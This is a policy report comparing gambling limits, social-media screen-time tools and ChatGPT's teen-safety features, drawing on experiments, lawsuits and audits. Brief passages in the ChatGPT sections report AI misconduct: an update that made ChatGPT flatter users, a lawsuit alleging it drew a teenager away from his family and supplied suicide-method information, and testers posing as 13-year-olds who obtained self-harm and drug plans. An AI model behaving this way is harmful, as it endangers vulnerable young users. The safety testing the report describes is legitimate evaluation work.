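The better a gambling limit works for the people who most need it, the more revenue the company loses. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 customers, of whom 950 lose £100 a year each and 50 lose £2,000 each, so it takes £195,000. A slogan that changes nobody's behaviour would cost the company almost nothing, while a limit that halves the losses of the 50 heaviest gamblers would cost it £50,000, about a quarter of its revenue.

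This makes a strict limit a costly signal in the sense described earlier, and may explain why the industry preferred reminders. A chatbot company's incentive is most like a gambling company's if it sells advertising, charges by use, or charges a flat fee and its heaviest users are the most likely to renew.

### From voluntary measures to law

By August 2015 the government had required machine players to choose whether or not to set a limit, but it had rejected a call from 90 councils to cut the maximum stake to £2. It made that cut in 2019, five years after the bookmakers' code took effect. The new rule stopped players from staking £100 on a spin, which they could still do after an alert.

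Nobody can say how much sooner the cut would have come without the code. The role of voluntary measures is clearer in advertising. In its 2023 plan for gambling reform, the government cited them as a reason not to adopt restrictions as strict as those in Belgium or Spain, as Newall and colleagues point out. One was the Premier League's agreement to end gambling sponsorship on the front of football shirts from August 2026. In the 2023–24 season, this would have removed only 7% of the gambling logos visible in an average match.

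Online slots had no legal stake limit until 2025. According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the maximum became £5 a spin for all adults on 9 April and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. In the same year, a compulsory levy replaced operators' voluntary contributions to research, prevention and treatment, so companies no longer decided how much to give.

Since 31 October 2025, operators have also had to ask customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, operators must provide an empty text box, as recommended after the bet365 trial, and customers who don't want a limit must decline it. Customers can still refuse or set a very high limit, such as £50,000. The rule will probably increase uptake considerably, but the trials give less reason to expect a large fall in spending.

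Legal requirements don't always work either. Britain banned gambling with credit cards in April 2020, and SBC News' *NatCen* (2024) reports an evaluation that found no impact on high-risk gamblers. Rules on the design of online games, in force since late 2021, seem to have worked better. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* concluded that people were playing less intensively, though the pandemic and the companies' own interventions make the cause hard to isolate.

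The Gambling Commission expected the first findings from NatCen's evaluation of the slot limits by the end of 2026. Until then, the main evidence is data from operators. According to the website AlienWP, sessions of more than an hour fell by 12% between the first quarter of 2025, just before the limits took effect, and the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the total number of sessions rose by 18%, to 202 million, and operators' revenue from slots rose by 12%, to £773 million. Some people may have divided their playing into shorter sessions. Revenue might have grown faster without the limits, and the totals don't show whether the people at greatest risk lost less.

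### Gamblers who go elsewhere

The industry's main argument against strict rules is that they push customers to unlicensed sites, which offer less protection. According to SBC News (2025), the regulator concluded that checks on what customers can afford could have sent some of them to the black market.

Some evidence on how many people leave comes from Norway, where the state gambling company did not let anyone lose more than 20,000 kroner a month. Auer and colleagues surveyed players who had gambled with the company in October 2016. Among those who reached the cap, 16% of high-risk players said they had then gambled with another provider, compared with 6% of low-risk players. The argument is therefore right that high-risk players are more likely to leave, but 71% of those who reached the cap said they did not play again until it reset. These answers are self-reported, and people who gamble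 on foreign sites may not admit it to researchers.

The growth in slots revenue in Britain makes it unlikely that the 2025 limits drove away a large part of the licensed market, though unlicensed sites could have grown at the same time. Voluntary limits may also drive customers away, since a company that imposes a strict limit alone may lose them to licensed rivals as well as unlicensed sites.

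## Screen-time tools and teen accounts on social media

Few gamblers set limits low enough to restrain them, and trials that redesigned the limits found no clear effect on how much people deposited. Time limits on social media worked better in one large experiment, where most people who could set a limit did so and spent less time on their apps. The platforms' own tools look much like the one in that experiment but are far easier to get past.

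### A limit that people chose and kept

In *Digital Addiction* (*American Economic Review*, 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use comes from habit and weak self-control. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not reveal the subject of the study. Every participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which apps they used and for how long, but not what they looked at. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day per participant.

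A random 60% of participants could also set a daily limit for each app. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before their time ran out, then blocked the app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. The researchers randomly split these participants into five groups. Four could "snooze" a limit to get more time after a wait of zero, two, five or 20 minutes, depending on the group, and the fifth could not snooze.

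Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limit-setting feature spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the tracked apps than the control group, or 16% less. The effect shrank only slightly over time, so novelty doesn't explain it. The average includes people who never set a limit. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks.

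The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Between three and six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the others. This is a more hopeful result than the one for Norwegian gamblers, who mostly went back to their old habits once their compulsory breaks ended.

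### Why a wait works better than a notice

Someone who decides at breakfast that 30 minutes of Instagram is enough may disagree in the thirtieth minute. A notice lets her decide again then, when the temptation is strongest. A hard limit can appear at the same minute with the same words, but it enforces what she decided at breakfast, much as Schelling's house buyer used a bet to bind himself to a price.

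Economists often model this kind of temptation by assuming that people give full weight to the present and discount everything later by a factor *β*, which is less than 1. Suppose another half hour of scrolling gives a benefit *b* now and a cost *c* tomorrow, in lost sleep. She continues if

*b* > *βc*.

With the invented values *b* = 5, *c* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, she compares *b* = 5 with *βc* = 4 and keeps scrolling. If she has to wait before the app opens again, and the wait is long enough for the scrolling to count as "later" too, she discounts both sides. She then continues only if *βb* > *βc*, or simply *b* > *c*. Since 5 is less than 8, she puts the phone down. Someone with a good reason to go on, such as a friend in trouble, can still do so after the wait.

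Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a trade-off between commitment and flexibility in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). People may abandon a limit they can never relax, while one they can relax instantly barely restrains them. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, the tools built into most phones, let users override a limit immediately.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 16% came from making limits hard to override, because the published figure combines all five versions, including the one with no wait. Allcott and colleagues left the comparison of the five versions for a separate paper. They also helped participants choose limits that matched the amount of screen time the participants themselves thought was good, and they expect that offering the feature without this help would have had a smaller effect.

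The result also may not apply to teenagers, since the participants were adults with an average age of 34. The effects were similar among those under 30, but the researchers think adolescents may have little wish to limit themselves.

People with access to limits spent less time on social media and reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than they intended. But their overall wellbeing rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers also estimated that 22% of participants lost less than ten minutes a day to poor self-control, so a strict limit for everybody would restrict many people who hardly need one.

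### TikTok's one-hour prompt

In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to limit social media use to 30 minutes a day by default, but Congress did not pass it. In March 2023 TikTok introduced its own default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can enter a passcode to get more time when the hour is up, according to TIME, so the default is closer to a reminder than a limit.

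The public knows how well TikTok's screen-time tool worked because of a redaction error. In October 2024, after an investigation of more than two years, 14 attorneys general sued TikTok over harm to young users. They had agreed to keep the company's internal documents confidential and blacked out the relevant passages, but a reporter could read the hidden text in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting it. The broadcaster NPR reviewed all the hidden passages before a judge sealed the complaint (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

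TikTok had tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The table compares this with the results for adults.

| Measure | People tested | How to get past it | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-set limits in Phone Dashboard | US adults | No wait for a fifth of users, a wait for three fifths, impossible for a fifth | −22 minutes (−16%) |
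| Payment for using less | US adults | Forgo the money | −56 minutes (−39%) |
| TikTok's one-hour prompt | Teenagers on TikTok | Enter a passcode | −1.5 minutes (−1.4%) |

Even with the prompt, the average teenager spent 47 minutes a day more on TikTok than the nominal one-hour limit. Averaging across all teenagers understates the prompt's effect on those who see it, since it appears only to those who reach an hour. But if half of them do so on a given day, the reduction among those who see it is still only about three minutes. The prompt was on by default and a timer detects the end of an hour perfectly, so it reached the teenagers it was meant for, but it did little to change what they did.

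TikTok deserves some credit for running a proper test, even with a weak result, but its plans for using that result are harder to defend. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that Kentucky's lawyers allege the company chose three measures of success, none of which was a cut in teenagers' screen time. The first was whether press coverage of the prompt was "improving public trust" in TikTok. The lawyers also allege that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics.

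A ten per cent drop from 108.5 minutes is about 11 minutes. A tool that worked as well on teenagers as Phone Dashboard's limits did on adults would have cut use by about 17 minutes, enough to trigger the review. Companies routinely set thresholds to catch surprising side effects of a new feature, which is an innocent explanation for this one. But a company that wanted teenagers to spend less time on its app would also have set a minimum reduction, and the lawyers found no sign of one.

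Other documents fit the view that the tools were reputational cover. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and a colleague described the aim as contributing to daily active users and retention. An executive called TikTok's "break" videos, which urge people to stop scrolling, "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". According to another document, "minors do not have executive function to control their screen time". If TikTok's staff believed that, they had little reason to expect much from a prompt that depends on self-control.

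TikTok told reporters that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". It also said it had voluntarily introduced default screen-time limits, linked accounts for parents and teenagers, and private accounts by default for users under 16. The warning about selective quotation is fair, because lawyers chose the excerpts to win a case and nobody outside the litigation can read the surrounding pages. A chat message from one manager also isn't company policy. This objection applies less to the test result. TikTok could have answered that result with a better figure from a later test, but it listed features rather than their effects.

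### Tools that also keep users

According to a complaint that the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) filed against ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, users who try to delete their accounts have to give a reason. If they choose "I'm on TikTok too much", TikTok reminds them that they can set a limit on their watch time instead. This may be good advice for someone who mostly enjoys the app, but the limit also helps the company keep a customer who was about to leave, which is consistent with the manager's remark about retention.

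TikTok also had a council of outside experts. According to Hawaii's lawyers, the experts recommended a seven-second delay on livestreams, similar to the delays television broadcasters use for live programmes, so moderators could catch sexual or dangerous content. TikTok's product team replied that it was "unwilling to consider" this.

TikTok stopped sending notifications to young users during certain hours of the night, a measure that did not rely on willpower, but it did so only years after its American launch. Hawaii's lawyers cite internal figures showing that almost 20% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were still active between midnight and 5 a.m. Without figures from before the change, it is impossible to tell whether it helped. One document shows that TikTok's staff knew continuous scrolling with few breaks made it harder for people to manage their time.

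A TikTok spokesperson called the Hawaii suit misleading and inaccurate and cited billions of dollars of spending on safety and more than 50 preset protections for teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Accused by State of Hawaii of Purposely Addicting Kids*. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had already dismissed the tools on NPR as "essentially empty gestures with very little to no effect" (WKAR, 2024). His criticism is fair for the one-hour prompt but may be too harsh for private accounts, which protect a 14-year-old from strangers without relying on her self-control.

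### Testing Instagram's promises

Instagram's Teen Accounts are similar to the teen modes that chatbot companies have since adopted. Meta, which owns Instagram, promises parents that these accounts limit unwanted contact and sensitive content and help teenagers control their use. Outside researchers can test many of these protections, unlike TikTok's prompt, by opening an account in the name of a fictional 14-year-old.

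Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who once ran Facebook's "Protect and Care" team, tested Meta's teen accounts in March 2025. In June and July, he worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University (NYU) and Northeastern University, to check the results. They and three campaign groups published the results that September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which compares Meta's promises with what the testers found.

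The team evaluated 47 safety tools according to TribLive, or 53 according to the SA Observer, which reported that only eight worked without major flaws. That is roughly one in six on either count. Béjar described most of the tools as "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed". For example, adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, which Teen Accounts were supposed to prevent, according to Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*.

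Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and was "dangerously speculative". It said that Teen Accounts led the industry in parental controls, and that they reduced unwanted contact and teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Meta is right that a count of failed tools doesn't measure how much danger teenagers are in. The count treats a minor tool the same as the block on messages from strangers, and a tool that testers can defeat may still stop most adults who aren't trying very hard. The campaign groups also used the findings to press Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, so they had an interest in a damning result. But "speculative" doesn't describe a test in which an adult's message reaches a teenager's account. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many such messages its systems block and how many get through.

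The tests of Instagram's tools resembled the FTC's undercover checks on game shops, but the FTC repeated its checks and reported a rate each time. The Instagram testers judged each tool only once, so Meta could dispute the verdicts or wait them out.

NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes a later audit by the university's Cybersafety Research Center of 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It found 51 broken, buried or missing. A buried feature is a less serious problem than a broken one, so 51 is not a count of outright failures. But adults could message teenagers, as in the earlier audit, and testers could get around restrictions on material about self-harm and eating disorders. Instagram therefore seems typical of these platforms. NYU researchers took part in both audits, so the two are not fully independent.

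### Parents and settings menus

Parental supervision depends on families finding and using it. TikTok lets parents cap a child's use at between 40 minutes and two hours a day. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for legislators, describes such tools as underused, difficult to navigate and often ineffective. It adds that they are scattered across separate apps, so a parent of two teenagers with four apps each may have to learn eight sets of controls.

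Allcott and colleagues describe the same problem with time limits, which most major platforms offer but people rarely use, partly because they sit deep in settings menus. In their experiment, a survey showed people the limits and guided them through the choice, and 89% set one. People who sign up for a study may be more willing to try things than typical users, but the gap is very large and suggests that low uptake on the platforms has more to do with design than with a lack of interest.

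Hawaii's lawyers allege that low uptake of the safety tools for TikTok's livestreams was deliberate. According to the document they quote, most users had little experience of the tools and did not know how they might help. This is evidence of neglect, but it does not prove that the low uptake was intended. A company that wanted more families to use a tool could test different prompts, as the bookmaker bet365 did with deposit limits, and publish the share of teenagers whose parents had linked an account, a figure it already has.

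Protections for teenagers also miss those who claim to be older. TikTok's staff wrote that without meaningful age checks, minors "would typically just lie about their age". According to Allyn and colleagues, the company told moderators not to act on reports of users under 13 unless the account itself identified them as under 13. Under that rule, a ten-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have kept an adult account without the default limits.

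### The European finding on TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, including children's.

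The Commission was not satisfied with tools that depend on users to restrain themselves. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's analysis, it suggested that TikTok must redesign its core features rather than rely on optional controls.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). A preliminary finding imposes no penalty, but if the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of ByteDance's worldwide annual turnover (PPC Land, 2026, *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*). The Commission announced the finding almost two years after opening its investigation, which lends some support to the usual complaint that regulators are slow.

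Regulators who target design have to separate features that people would rather not have from features they enjoy, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking users what they would choose in advance. Someone who would gladly allow herself more of a feature tomorrow is enjoying it, while someone who would restrict it is struggling with self-control. They call for more research on this distinction. They also point out that people can overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it, with estimates for individual platforms ranging from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in the United States. New York's SAFE for Kids Act is narrower, barring platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to users under 18 unless a parent consents.

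### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Thousands of social media addiction cases had been filed, and hers was the first to reach trial.

The verdict stands for now because a judge refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta's lawyers filed a notice of appeal in July, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube is appealing too, NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports.

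Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, but the pending cases make it matter. If another 1,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe another $6 billion. Liability on that scale would work like the hostage in Raub's model. Its advantage over a voluntary pledge is that the company can't take it back, but it is also slow and uncertain. This case concerned a plaintiff's childhood some years ago, so it is little guide to how a jury would judge today's teen accounts.

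### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone furthest, with a 2024 law that bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. The ban took effect in December 2025. Platforms that systematically fail to keep children off can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

The first official results from Australia's under-16 social media ban show a modest effect. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in about three months, while the share using a platform with or without an account fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the later figures come from 803 children aged 10 to 15. Children may also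 underreport online activity they know is forbidden. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different study, which found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media.

If everyone with an account also used it, these figures imply that the share of children who used social media without an account rose from about 34% to 39%. Some of them may be watching on a parent's account or without logging in, so protections designed for teenagers don't apply. As a side effect, the ban may have removed some children from the teen accounts that platforms had built for them, while they kept using the platforms.

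Most children who had accounts before the ban kept them or opened new ones, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, blames the companies for failing to check ages effectively. It has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), the government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, which also reduce a behaviour without ending it. Courts were due to hear legal challenges to the law in November 2026.

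Meta gives a more flattering account of the first year, saying the ban affected 1.5 million accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. But this figure doesn't show how many children stopped using Instagram or Facebook, because a child can quickly open another account.

Allcott and colleagues raise the concern that age limits could push children towards less regulated services. AI chatbots are an obvious candidate, but the Australian data showed no statistically significant change in their use (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Most of the children were still on social media, so few had needed to look for a replacement.

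## OpenAI's features, from break reminders to ChatGPT for Teens

Within about a year, OpenAI added most of the tools that social media platforms had already tried, including break reminders, parental controls and a separate mode for teenagers. It also began alerting parents when a teenager's chats suggested serious danger. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. Even a small flaw in these features could therefore affect many children.

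### What OpenAI knew about heavy use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of people's emotional use of ChatGPT. For one, OpenAI used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most people showed few such cues, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

The other study was an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day. In all nine groups, people who chatted for longer tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

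The researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted, and lonely people may chat more. The experiment is a good reason to pay attention to heavy users, but it doesn't show that shorter sessions would make them less lonely. It also included no teenagers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also worried about teenagers, and in 2025 he called "emotional overreliance" on the technology a "really common thing" among young people, according to Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*.

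### Lawsuits and launches

OpenAI introduced break reminders in early August 2025. Three weeks later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself that April. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

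If the Raines' figure is right, OpenAI could already detect this kind of danger but had no way to tell anyone who might help. Parental alerts give it one. OpenAI launched them with its first parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the attorneys general of California and Delaware among those the company had worked with. Both were then reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, so the company had good reason to want their approval.

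| Date | Step | Events shortly before or around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders | OpenAI withdrew an update in April that had made ChatGPT flatter its users |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | The Raines sued in August |
| October 2025 | Expert council of eight outside specialists | Bereaved parents testified to the US Senate in September |
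| January 2026 | Age prediction | Seven more lawsuits in November, over suicides and mental health crises |
| February 2026 | Announcement of a "trusted contact" feature for adults | A California court combined the mental health cases into one proceeding |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Meta agreed the same month to pay up to $18 billion over claims that it addicted children |

Bad news about chatbots came so often in these months that almost any launch date would have followed some, so this table doesn't establish that OpenAI acts only under pressure. The Raines' lawsuit can't have prompted the break reminders, which came first. It is much more likely to have hastened the parental controls, though OpenAI may have started work on them earlier.

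OpenAI also used the features in its case against stricter rules. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), it announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers and compared keeping them off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet. OpenAI may well believe this, but the post shows that the reminders had a political use as well as a protective one.

### How the features work and who can turn them off

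A break reminder needs only a timer, and the user can dismiss it and carry on. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists no setting that lets parents make the reminders more frequent or harder to dismiss.

Parents who want a firm limit can set Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT at certain times. These are the closest match to the limits that worked in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, because a teenager can't tap past them. But they are off by default, and parents can set them only after linking accounts.

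A parental alert requires more steps. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. Alerts are then on by default, but OpenAI may not be able to send any for a few hours. When software detects signs of self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers look at the case and decide whether to notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent learns the type of concern but can't read the chats. OpenAI also notifies parents if it permanently closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

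Why have people review the cases? The conversations that matter are rare, so even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts, and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. If the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it flags 1,350 teenagers correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Only 12% of the flags would be right. Parents who received all of them would soon stop taking them seriously, and some would confront a child who had only been writing a sad story. (The numbers are invented, except that 1,500 in a million is the rate OpenAI has estimated for all its users.)

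Review takes time, however, and a teenager in immediate danger may not have much. It also adds another chance for error, because a reviewer can dismiss a real crisis.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts and any Quiet Hours. The parent gets a notice if the teenager does this. Letting teenagers unlink is defensible because some need privacy from a parent, and the notice will probably discourage many from unlinking. But a teenager determined to hide something can still switch the alerts off.

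When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it applied extra content protections to a teenager's account once a parent had linked to it. Age prediction made such protections automatic for many more users. The software estimates age from how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they have given. Users classified as minors get the teen version. Adults who are misclassified can verify their age to have the restrictions removed.

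This change from opt-in to default is probably OpenAI's most important improvement. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the resulting features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI restricts material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, and tells ChatGPT not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also added homework reminders and Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that guides students through a problem instead of just answering it. Parents, but not teenagers, can loosen one of the content filters.

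Adults have a weaker counterpart to the parental alert. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, and the feature is now available. The user chooses one person, whom OpenAI can notify if it has a serious concern about suicide. This respects adults' privacy, but it helps only people who set it up before they needed it.

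### OpenAI's figures on distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two groups each included about 1.2 million people and the third about 560,000, though the groups may overlap.

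OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these estimates while defending the Raines' lawsuit. A company that cared only about its reputation would hardly have volunteered that more than a million people a week were talking to its product about suicide.

OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary conversations. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI trained the model, wrote the test and reported the score itself.

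Grading such answers is also difficult. The clinicians who helped OpenAI assess them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI has since added tests of how its models respond to users under 18 to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and goods that minors can't legally buy. They are useful for comparing one model with the next. But they use a model that has already received its instructions for teenagers, so they don't test what happens when the software mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, or whether alerts reach parents.

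### How long teenagers chat

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A California law requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

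These numbers are reassuring about the typical teenager, who spends far less time on ChatGPT than the teenagers in TikTok's test spent on that app, but they are much less informative about the teenagers at risk. The Reuters story doesn't give the period over which the 2% was measured, and the figure's meaning depends heavily on it. If nearly 2% of teenagers chat for three hours straight every day, they account for about 3.6 minutes of the 15-minute average (2% of 180 minutes), or roughly a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. If 2% have done so once in several months, the figure may reflect little more than a few late nights before exams.

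The average can also hide days of heavy use. A teenager who chats for 100 minutes every Saturday and never on other days averages 14 minutes a day. The figures also depend on whom OpenAI counts as a teenager. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes the teen version as the default for accounts identified as under 18. If the figures cover only those accounts, they leave out every teenager who passes for an adult, and teenagers who want long, unrestricted conversations have the most reason to pass for one.

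OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The Reuters story mentions no comparison with chats that had no reminder, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI's reminders work better than TikTok's prompt, which reduced use by 1.5 minutes a day compared with use without it.

All conversations end eventually, and some would have ended in those five minutes anyway. As a rough model, suppose long chats end at a steady rate, and that from the moment a reminder would appear they last another *m* minutes on average. The share ending within five minutes without any reminder is then

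1 − *e*^(−5/*m*).

If *m* is 8, the share is 46%, and the reminder may have changed almost nothing. If *m* is 30, the share is 15%, and the reminder led about a third of users to stop. OpenAI could find out which value of *m* is closer by withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers for a few weeks, much as the evaluation of the bookmakers' code compared shops with and without it. It would also need to measure total daily use, because a teenager who takes a ten-minute break and then chats until midnight counts as a success in the published figure.

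### The tests by Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on the same day. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had run a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, before the launch. After the launch, its testers confirmed that their accounts were in the new mode and repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

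Some of the protections held up. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions that would facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). In 2025, by contrast, watchdog researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds found that ChatGPT typically warned them but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, as Ortutay reports. The two groups used different prompts, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but this looks like real progress on one of the most serious dangers.

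ChatGPT was worse at recognising when a teenager needed help from someone else. After the launch, it failed to refer the user to a crisis service in more than one in four of the cases where the institute thought it should have. The institute also sets a pass mark of 95% for five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. Some protections did worse in the new mode than before. The teen mode may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT between the two rounds.

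OpenAI replied that, in its own larger-scale data, the number of times ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s increased during the period. This doesn't answer the criticism. If the occasions that call for a referral rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and appropriate referrals rise from 800 to 1,050, ChatGPT displays the hotline 31% more often but misses 30% of the occasions instead of 20%.

A better defence would be that some of the misses may be matters of judgment, because people disagree about when a referral is warranted. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about the quality of answers, and a teenager who says an exam "killed" him doesn't need a hotline number. But this defence is less convincing for the harms the institute considers most severe.

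OpenAI and the testers disagree more sharply about parental alerts. Testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, though Fried reports that some of their conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating lasted up to an hour. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI responds that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

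This is a reasonable objection, and OpenAI's instructions for parents do mention a delay of a few hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and some had not, but that none produced a timely alert. OpenAI said only that the tests "may" have ended too early. If the testers shared the account names, OpenAI could check how long each account had been linked, which should settle this part of the dispute.

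Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness because a parent is most likely to link accounts after noticing something is wrong, and the alerts may not work that evening.

Testers did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and the institute concluded that the system relies on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. That would be a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who first talks about suicide on the night he is most at risk. The reviewers may also have played a part, if they judged that the testers' conversations did not show acute distress.

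The institute also registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT repeatedly, over many days, that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts never moved to the teen version. OpenAI said it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protection, though less than in the teen version.

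OpenAI has reason to be cautious about taking a stated age at face value, because adults joke about their age and some parents let a child borrow their account. But in September 2025 it promised that when it was unsure of a user's age, it would "take the safer route and apply teen settings proactively". Giving a user who says she is 13 weaker protection for two weeks only partly keeps that promise. The company could justify the change by publishing how often its software mistakes adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults.

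Testers found that teenagers could get out of Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from their message. OpenAI said this was intentional, because it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is defensible for homework, since a student who only wants to check an answer has a good reason to leave, but it means parents can't rely on the feature to keep a teenager in Study Hours.

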